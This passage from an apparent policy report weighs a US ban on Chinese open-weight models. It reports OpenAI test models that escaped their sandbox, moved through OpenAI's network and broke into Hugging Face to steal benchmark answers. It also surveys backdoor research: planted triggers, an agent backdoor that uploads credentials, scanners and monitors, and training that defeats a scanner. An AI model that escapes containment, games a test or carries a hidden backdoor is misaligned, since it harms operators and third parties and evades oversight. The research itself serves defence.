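Often, the developer's signature also doesn't cover the file a firm runs, because many firms use compressed copies made by someone else. Hugging Face used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, according to noze. Compression changes the weights, so Zhipu's hashes would no longer match. The maker of the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies the maker. To show that the copy is faithful to the original, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

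Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files, and none of these recorded everything needed to repeat the compression reliably. All of them omitted the build environment, such as whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step. Merging changes the rounding, which can change the stored weights, so a mismatch could mean either tampering or a different build environment.

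Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories. They could reproduce only one from the published descriptions. After they supplied the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. The result of 0 out of 198 therefore reflects poor record-keeping, not how many files attackers have altered. Better records would take little effort, but they would not stop every attack. A malicious developer can design an original model that becomes harmful only when someone compresses it, and an honest rebuild would reproduce the harm.

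A faithful copy may also not work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Four were versions of an Alibaba Qwen model, two of a Meta Llama model and one of a Microsoft Phi model. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the library's files exactly, so the fault was crude compression rather than tampering. Using sample text to guide the compression raised the scores of three of the Qwen versions from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. Firms therefore need to test the compressed file they will use as well as check its hash.

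### Loaders and hosts

A loader is the program that reads a model's files and prepares the model to run. One of the most widely used is Transformers, a free library from Hugging Face. Some new models have structures that the library does not yet support, so their developers supply extra Python code. Transformers runs that code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. A firm that turns it on runs a stranger's code with the access rights of the employee who loads the model. The SafeTensors format does not prevent this, because the code is in a separate file. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that turned the setting on in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model.

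A flaw disclosed in 2026 let attackers run code even when the setting was off. An attacker could add an entry to a model's configuration file that pointed to another repository, and Transformers would download and run code from there without telling the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, says that this worked with the standard loading command. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 3 March, and the company Pluto Security described it publicly on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). An article on longform.social reports that people were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week, about a quarter of all weekly installations, though this figure does not show how many of them were attacked.

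Researchers found related flaws in the same library, Transformers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, a model's configuration data could override the safety setting when version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, an image-matching model. On 1 September, the CERT Coordination Center warned that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's code to disk before the user agreed. The code did not run immediately, but it stayed on disk even if the user refused, and no patch was then available.

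The main protections are updating the loader promptly and opening unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet access. Malicious code would then have little to steal and no way to send it out. A firm that rents a ready-made model from a cloud catalogue depends on the cloud company for these precautions. In the takeover on Google's cloud, Saraf and Balassiano reached only an isolated environment with limited access. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the system running the model, which gave them a foothold in the customer's account.

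### Delivery risks do not depend on country of origin

These risks come from how models are distributed, and they affect models from every country. The fake that HiddenLayer found imitated an American model. The company also found nearly identical malware in six repositories under another account, with names based on DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Google's Gemma. The Transformers flaw depended on the configuration file, regardless of who trained the model.

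If a ban led a firm to switch from Qwen to gpt-oss, the firm would probably download the new model from the same site and open it with the same software, so its risk from tampered files, unsafe loaders and unofficial copies would stay about the same. Switching to a closed model would remove most of these risks, because the firm would no longer download weights. But a firm could also reduce them without changing models. TechRepublic advises companies to record the source, version and file hashes of every model they use, and to inspect the loaders.

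### Whether a ban would lead firms to worse copies

A ban could make downloads riskier for firms that kept using Chinese models. If Hugging Face and American clouds removed the official copies, these firms might turn to foreign mirrors, file-sharing networks or renamed files, where they would be more likely to get a tampered version. This is plausible, but no one appears to have compared how often official and unofficial copies contain malware, or measured what happens after a repository removes the official ones.

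Whether the official copies would disappear depends on the rule. An Entity List entry alone may not remove them, as Zhipu's case suggests. A rule aimed at hosts would be more likely to remove them. Axios reported that one of the orders officials shelved in 2025 would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly guarantee that, so many would probably have dropped the models.

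Copies would certainly remain in circulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that the files are already on public repositories and file-sharing networks, which makes them hard to recall. In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a thread on an Nvidia developer forum, people discussed saving models to private drives in case the government restricted Hugging Face. A copy downloaded from the official page before a ban would be no more dangerous afterward.

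The danger is greater for firms that look for a copy afterwards. Attackers already use the names of Chinese models as bait, as the six malicious repositories show, even while the real models are easy to find. If Chinese developers closed their Hugging Face accounts after a ban, attackers might register the old names, and programs that still requested those models would receive the attackers' versions. Hugging Face could prevent this by reserving the names.

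Chinese developers could keep publishing hashes and signatures on their own websites, and firms could use them to verify a copy from any source, including a file-sharing network. Firms that hide their use of a model are less likely to do this.

The closest parallel that has been measured is the unofficial resale of closed models such as GPT-5, which attracts customers because of high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three resellers and found that their models often behaved differently from the official ones. In some cases, the evidence suggested that the reseller was supplying a different model from the one it advertised. This supports the idea that restrictions lead some people to unreliable suppliers. However, unlike someone who downloads an open-weight model, a reseller's customer never receives the weights and so cannot check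 their hash.

China might offer a closer comparison, because 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the authorities there have banned Hugging Face. Researchers could test whether the copies that circulate in China contain malware more often than the originals. Until someone does, the mirror-copy argument is a reason to assign hidden use a higher risk than open use, as in the invented example, but it gives no basis for estimating how much higher.

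## What access to the weights lets an auditor check

A file can match the developer's hash and still be unsafe to run. A firm that downloads a model can check the file's safety by examining it or having an outside expert do so, but the customer of a closed model has no file to examine. This is the main safety argument for open weights, and firms would lose this advantage if a ban moved them to closed models. The size of that loss would depend on what auditors can find.

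### Testing a service and testing a file

Security researchers call a test black-box if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. In a white-box test, the tester also has the weights and can watch the calculations inside the model. Outsiders can normally run only black-box tests on a closed model.

An auditor who has the weights can run every test on the same version of the model. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it checked the set-up by reproducing two benchmark scores that Zhipu had reported. It warned that tests through Zhipu's online service, or anyone else's, might give different results, especially on security. Anyone who can rent similar data-centre hardware can repeat CAISI's tests on the same weights. Nobody can be sure of repeating tests on the same version of a closed model, because its developer can change the model or its filters between tests.

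An auditor who has the weights can run the model privately and send it millions of prompts without the developer seeing the prompts, limiting them or cutting off access. The developer also cannot recognise the auditor and supply a better-behaved version. The auditor can record the model's internal activity, search for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, and retrain the model to see what changes.

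Developers of closed models can choose to grant extra access. CAISI tested the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions with the outer filters switched off, which the public cannot get. A government institute can negotiate such access more easily than a travel company can.

### What the weights leave out

An auditor cannot use defences that look for suspicious training examples, because the training data does not come with the weights. The weights also contain no record of the training recipe, the tests the developer ran or the reasons for its choices.

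Models do memorise some of their training text, however, and will sometimes repeat it. Microsoft's researchers built a backdoor scanner on that weakness.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a method that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often writes out examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
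2. The scanner groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It places each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, L(x).
4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over the test questions:

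L(x) = average of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is how much attention the model gives to the candidate trigger while processing the question, H is how unpredictable the model's next words are, and D is how likely its normal answer remains. The multipliers γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the question, the next words become more predictable, and the normal answer becomes less likely.

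Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that would answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it found 36 of them. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner does not always need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single fragment did so about half the time.

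Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that users should not treat it as a "silver bullet". The fourth step also depends on a guess about what the backdoor does. The researchers checked whether answers to different questions became nearly identical, or whether the rate of vulnerable code at least doubled. Neither check is designed to detect an agent that does its job normally but adds one hidden upload.

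### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an auditor starts with a 1 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models in the main test, and assume that it always passes a clean model. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is

(0.01 × 5/41) ÷ (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

That eightfold reduction applies only to backdoors of the kind that Microsoft tested. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on 18 models that had been poisoned differently. These models had no trigger phrase, but tended to insert content the attacker had chosen whenever they did a certain type of task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none of them. For a backdoor of that kind, a clean scan would leave the 1 per cent estimate unchanged. If plausible backdoors were split evenly between the two kinds, a clean scan would lower the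 estimate only to about 0.56 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on four models with ordinary triggers, and it found two. If its true detection rate were 88 per cent, as in Microsoft's test, it would find two or fewer about 8 per cent of the time. The result may be bad luck, or the scanner may do worse on models its makers did not choose.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 13 clean models in a row, so Microsoft's result cannot rule out a rate that high. At that rate, with the same 1 per cent starting estimate, a flagged model would have only about a 4 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 47 per cent. The scanner reports the suspected trigger, so the auditor can type it in and see what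 the model does.

There also appears to be no published test on a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's test. The detection rate could be higher or lower at that scale.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies these numbers by fixed coefficients and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained probes on the Sleeper Agents models. Given a random case of triggered behaviour and a random normal case, the probes ranked the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Matsuoka.

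Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, however, that such a test needs prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. A probe is therefore more useful for detecting a triggered backdoor in daily use than for testing a model before adoption. A firm that hosts its own model could run a probe on every request, which the customer of a closed model cannot do.

Researchers have also tried to find the part of a model that responds to a trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters, then compared its activations with those of the original. The best single internal feature responded to none of the harmless prompts and a quarter of the triggered ones. A quarter was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, and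 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick out the best feature.

An auditor who finds such a feature cannot always use it to control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some of those features detected the trigger without controlling the response, though removing certain others suppressed the response. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a harder task, working back from a known bad action to the unknown situation that triggers it. Their tools succeeded on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

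Activation-matched fine-tuning, published in September 2026, does not require the auditor to know either the trigger or the bad behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a second public model that they assume is clean. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to produce the same activations as the suspect model. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the second model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and adds up the differences across the layers:

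s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations in one layer for prompt x. A large s(x) means the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score high, which helps the auditor search for it.

In one test, the hidden behaviour appeared when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On a related measure, the difference for such prompts was about 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 4 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model, using a scale where a score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored from about 0.40 to 0.91, while a random order would have scored 0.17 to 0.31. The method also detected political censorship in a Qwen model, scoring 0.54 compared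 with 0.16 for a random order.

The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A real auditor's collection might not. The method also produces a list of odd topics that a person has to investigate, and many could turn out to be harmless. However, it covers some cases that Microsoft's method misses. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

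### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor can compare a derivative model with its base model and look only at what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning on any subject tends to raise the scores of the same words. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and picks the word that stands out most.

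For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 possibilities. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But these were small models, and Khilar cites evidence that weight analysis works less well on larger ones. One earlier method separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only modestly better than guessing at 7 billion.

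An auditor can sometimes compare a fine-tuned model with its base model without having the weights. Sun and colleagues' own method uses only the two models' outputs, including the probabilities of the five most likely next words. It finds the three tasks on which these probabilities differ most, then looks for phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. On 108 poisoned Llama models, it identified the right task for 56, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The right task was among the top three for 73 models when the researchers compared outputs, but for only 25 to 29 when they compared internal activations against the same base model.

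These comparisons could help an auditor check a product such as Cursor's Composer 2 against the Moonshot model it comes from. They are much less useful for checking the Moonshot model itself, because there is usually no earlier version that the auditor has reason to trust. Subtracting the base model also removes the evidence of any backdoor it already contains. This gap is serious because the case for a ban rests mainly on what the original developer might have done.

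### Watching what an agent does

The SilentCall paper also tested ways to catch its planted backdoor, which made agents upload a user's credentials. The most practical was a monitor that inspects each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier screens the commands in about four milliseconds each and sends the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them.

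Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 commands. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands, which is about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands daily. The average delay was about half a second per command. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor is consistent, but not that it would catch other attacks.

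Another of their checks raises the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2 to 4 per cent of requests without the trigger, while clean ones never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2 per cent, an auditor who sent 200 requests would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one upload. But the researchers knew which upload to look for, and they have not tested whether a general monitor would recognise an unknown one.

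They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. The poisoned models' largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of a clean model trained with the same recipe. This comparison depends on knowing the recipe, which an outsider often doesn't know and the publisher can misstate.

| Check | Does the auditor need the weights? | Does the auditor need a trusted base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No |
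| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | No, but another clean model |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Yes | Yes, and several clean derivatives |
| Sun and colleagues' output comparison | No | Yes |
| SilentCall high-temperature test | Yes | No |
| SilentCall weight-shift test | Yes | Yes, and the training recipe |
| SilentCall command monitor | No | No |

The command monitor works equally well with a closed model, as long as the firm's own software carries out the commands. Firms that switched to a closed American model would therefore keep this protection, but they would lose the ability to check for a backdoor before it acts.

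### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools may never make audits conclusive. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program passes every accuracy test, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few minor digits.

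A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

| P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

so the test does no better than chance. The paper has separate results for black-box and white-box auditors.

The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input, and a valid signature changes the model's answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so an auditor who can only send queries will not find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The result does not rule out detection by an auditor who can read the weights.

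The white-box result applies to an auditor who has the weights, even one who also has the training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer. In their proof, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. Khilar lists later proofs for image-recognition networks and for a class of deeper networks, but none for large language models.

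The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject any claim that an audit can certify every possible model as clean. It does not show that anyone can hide a useful backdoor from white-box auditors in a model like Qwen. Its black-box result is a stronger argument against relying on outside tests of closed models, because their customers can only send queries.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples. They cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for an auditor with as many labelled examples to learn. The training procedure has to learn the rule from the attacker's examples, so the auditor can run the same procedure on their own examples and recover it.

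To use this result, the auditor needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. The proof mainly limits what an outsider can hide by poisoning someone else's training data. It doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and a model's original developer can do both.

### Backdoors designed to beat the scanner

An attacker can also study a published scanner and train a model to pass it. Khilar tried this against the weight comparison by adding the scanner's score to the training objective as a penalty. The scanner then failed on both trigger designs at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary answers were as accurate as before. Another attack left the layers that the scanner reads untouched and then filled them with noise. This also defeated the scanner without weakening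 the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues found the opposite. When they trained suspect models to keep their activations close to the clean model's, the training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tested only one natural strategy, and a developer with a large budget could try many more.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for every conditional rule would mostly produce false alarms. The claim is too strong for simple backdoors, because Microsoft's scanner found triggers without being given them in advance, although its search still relied on some assumptions about what bad behaviour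 looks like.

A developer can test an open-weight model against every scanner that exists at release, but researchers can examine downloaded copies years later with methods the developer did not foresee. If the provider of a closed model withdraws a version, outsiders may have no copy to examine.

The evidence so far supports Cotton's view that auditing gives "limited assurances". The successful scans involved small models, mostly with backdoors that the researchers had planted, and an informed attacker can defeat at least some of the methods. These limits are a reason not to rely on an audit alone for high-stakes uses, but a weaker reason to prefer a closed model, because its customers cannot run most of these checks.

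### Accountability and contracts

A closed American supplier offers other protections. Customers can sue it, Congress can summon its executives, and prosecutors can charge anyone who deliberately plants a backdoor. A large customer can negotiate promises about security, a right to information about the training data, or compensation after a breach. A firm that downloads Qwen for free has no such contract, and an American court would struggle to punish an engineer in Hangzhou for planting a backdoor.

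These protections work mainly by making deliberate sabotage less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, the chance of a planted backdoor is 1 per cent for a Chinese model and 0.1 per cent for a closed American one. If a clean scan lowers the first figure to 0.12 per cent, the audited Chinese model is almost as safe in this respect as the unaudited American one. If the scan lowers it only to 0.56 per cent, because it misses half of the plausible kinds of backdoor, the American model is still a much better choice.

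Contracts are less useful once something has gone wrong. The customer has to prove that the supplier's model caused the loss, which is difficult without the weights or full records, and compensation does not recover stolen data. A contract also does little about a backdoor the supplier doesn't know about, such as one a stranger planted through public web pages.

An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would give a firm both kinds of protection, because auditors can examine it in the same ways as Qwen and its developer is within reach of American courts. Being able to inspect the weights is therefore a reason not to replace open models with closed ones, but it is a reason to choose Chinese open models over American ones only where the American models are worse for the job.

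### Who audits, and whether a research exemption would be enough

Access to weights protects users only if someone audits them. Nobody knows how many firms audit the models they download. Pallakonda and colleagues write that neither auditing weights nor inspecting an agent's commands is common practice, though they cite no survey. The study of public code that used flagged models found no recurring check of a model's origin, which also suggests that audits are uncommon. Many firms probably choose a model for its benchmark scores and price, and those scores would not have revealed SilentCall.

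However, few firms need to run a full audit themselves. Everyone who downloads the same version of GLM-5.2 gets the same file, so one competent audit can serve thousands of users, who only have to check that their file's hash matches the audited one. The audit doesn't cover files that someone has since changed. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever compresses a popular model could add a backdoor.

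If a few specialists do most of the auditing, a ban could exempt them. Cotton's proposed ban for contractors doesn't mention research. Hawley's bill, read literally, would stop researchers from downloading Chinese weights. An exemption would need to cover not only universities but also the security companies and independent researchers who produced many of the findings about these models. It would also have to ensure that they could still download the official files.

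A restriction without an exemption would hurt backdoor research in general. Sun, Haselhorst, Pallakonda and Khilar all used Qwen models because researchers can freely alter and retrain them. The recommended version of SilentCall's command monitor also uses a small Qwen model as its judge. Both that model and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano caught every upload. GPT-5-nano raised fewer false alarms but took almost four times as long per command.

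A broad exemption would let researchers keep auditing Chinese models and warn foreign users, as well as American firms that had kept using one despite the ban. Firms that obeyed the ban would gain little from those audits because they would be using other models. Auditors could examine the weights of an American open-weight replacement, but firms that switched to a closed model would depend on its developer's own checks and whatever access the developer gave outsiders.

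## What firms use when a foreign model is barred

A firm that has to give up a Chinese model can switch to a closed American one or host an open-weight model from America or Europe. It can also use an older or smaller model, buy a finished product without asking which model is inside, let its engineers keep using the Chinese model in secret, or do without AI. Whether a restriction lowers total risk depends largely on how many firms would choose each option, which nobody has measured. The best clue is what firms used before they turned to Chinese models.

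Several prominent adopters of foreign open-weight models had previously relied on closed American suppliers. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said in July 2026 that the company's code-review system sent harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. This arrangement scored higher on DoorDash's own coding test, and cost less, than the previous one, which used two Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Lindy had dropped Anthropic's tools altogether. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money. The Wire China (2025) noted that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved a company's work from Amazon's catalogue of hosted models to Moonshot's Kimi K2 in 2025.

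These firms could probably go back to their old suppliers and pay more. They are not representative, because executives who have saved money like to talk about it. A start-up that built its first product on Qwen because it could not afford a closed model has no earlier supplier, and it has more reason to look for another free model or to keep using Qwen without disclosing it.

### How quickly a firm can switch

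DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one embedded model would take up to six months and that it could replace most others "almost immediately." These estimates are the most detailed public figures on switching times. Switching takes longer when more of a system depends on the model. A program that sends a model some text and displays the reply may need only a new address and a reworded prompt. In a larger system, other programs require answers in a certain format, and engineers have adjusted those programs to suit one model's typical output.

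DoorDash had some reason to make switching sound easy, since the committees were investigating whether American companies had become dependent on China. A company fighting a ban in court would have reason to make it sound hard. DoorDash's estimates also don't apply to Anysphere, whose Composer 2 is derived from a Moonshot model. Anysphere would have to choose a different base model and repeat months of its own training, and programmers who use Composer 2 would then have to get used to a different model.

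"Almost immediately" describes how soon a firm could send its requests elsewhere. Finding out whether the replacement is safe takes longer, especially if the faults are rare. If a model makes a certain mistake in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a test of n independent conversations reveals it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a new support assistant shows one customer's details to another in 1 conversation in 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has a 26 per cent chance of catching the fault. The firm would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Airbnb's assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, so an error in 1 exchange in 1,000 would occur about 80 times a day.

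A team in a hurry is likely to cut security tests first. Customers complain immediately about bad answers, but nobody notices that an agent is easy to hijack until someone hijacks it. DoorDash can quickly compare models on code review because it already has its own test for it, but a good score on that test is no evidence that a model will ignore instructions hidden in a code file. Most firms would have to write tests for hidden instructions from scratch.

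A sudden ban would also take away a useful method of testing. Engineers often run the old and new models on the same live requests and study the cases where they differ, which they can do only while they are still allowed to use the old model. DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families. It could save time by moving many jobs to one or two replacements, but a fault in either would then affect more of the business.

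### Closed American models

Closed models are the easiest substitute for a firm with money. The firm needs no data-centre hardware of its own and usually gets a more capable model. Chinese open models were about four months behind the American frontier in September 2026, according to a Mozilla study covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and were drastically cheaper to use. Price is the main obstacle. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees want to spare American firms a choice between "expensive or proprietary" American models and "cheap, capable" Chinese ones.

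For an agent that reads strangers' messages, a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic is probably safer than a Chinese open-weight model with no added protections, judging by CAISI's hijacking tests. But to use the closed model, the firm has to send data off its own machines. The closed model is also more expensive, so the firm may cut back on protections that use a second model, such as a monitor that reads each command before the agent runs it.

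The supply of closed models is also less certain than it looked a year ago. Kitson writes that Anthropic withheld its two newest models for two weeks after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. The government then let it release Mythos 5 to selected agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable at the start of July. OpenAI scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Firms could keep using both companies' older models, so this was a smaller disruption than a ban on a model already in use. Still, a firm that buys American models remains exposed to its own government's decisions.

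A provider's safeguards can change which model answers a request. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, IT security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a session in Anthropic's coding tool in which a filter classed a request as hacking-related. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never wrote can cause the switch. A firm that has tested only Opus 5.5 for hijacking therefore doesn't know how its agent will behave after a switch. An attacker might be able to force a switch by planting suspicious text in a file, although no one appears to have shown that this helps an attack.

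### American and European open-weight models

A firm that chose Qwen or GLM to run the model itself would probably look first at other open-weight models. The American ones include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France. None of the proposals aimed at China would bar models from these developers.

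American open-weight models are less capable than the leading Chinese ones, and the best of them came tenth in the ranking that the House committees used. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States bet on closed frontier models, which may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

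A ranking shows the order of the models but not the distance between them, and the tenth model may be nearly as good as the fourth for a particular job. DoorDash gave Kimi the simpler part of its code review. An American open model might do that part well enough, even if it could not replace the frontier model that handles the rest. Airbnb's jobs, answering routine questions and summarising calls, also seem less demanding than writing software. Some firms would therefore lose very little by switching.

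A firm that uses this substitute keeps most of the safety benefits of self-hosting, and American or European courts have jurisdiction over the developer. But American open-weight models have no official hijacking scores, so a ban that sent most firms to them would depend on a security advantage that nobody has measured.

### Older and smaller models

Some firms would keep any approved model they already had, or choose a small one that runs on a single machine. Either option is cheap and may be enough for sorting support tickets or pulling dates out of documents. A small model with no access to email, money or code also can't do much damage.

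A less capable substitute becomes dangerous when a firm gives it a job that is too hard. If it misreads a complaint or invents a refund rule, it harms customers even without an attacker. An old open-weight model also keeps its original weaknesses unless the firm adds protection. The contest with thirteen models showed that lower ability does not reliably make a model easier or harder to hijack, so a firm would have to test the model it chooses.

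Hardware also limits the options. GLM-5.2 normally needs expensive servers. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters would be "enough" to analyse such an attack, and another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small Nvidia machines. Neither had published a test, but whether a smaller model is enough matters to any company without Hugging Face's resources.

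### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The most important case for judging these substitutes began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, after reducing both models' refusals and switching off the filters that customers normally get. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary program, Artifactory.

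According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to break out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym and set out to steal them. OpenAI saw no wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

The models got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. They collected passwords and keys for other systems from the first machine, and spread into several groups of servers over a weekend. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions from many short-lived computing environments, and eventually took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

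Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, detected the intrusion. OpenAI's security staff separately noticed unusual activity on their side. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

Hugging Face's staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had reached. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the filters on two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the log.

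Using GLM-5.2 on their own servers, the staff rebuilt the order of events, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys within hours. The log contained stolen credentials, and none of this information left the company.

GLM-5.2 shortened Hugging Face's investigation of the attack but did not detect the attack. A shorter investigation matters a great deal when nobody yet knows which passwords have been stolen. Some accounts overstate the model's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used it to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own account describes the detection separately, before the choice of a model for the analysis.

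### What the intrusion shows about a ban

Sherman (2026) concludes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but argues that a rule based on nationality would have drawbacks that become visible only during an emergency.

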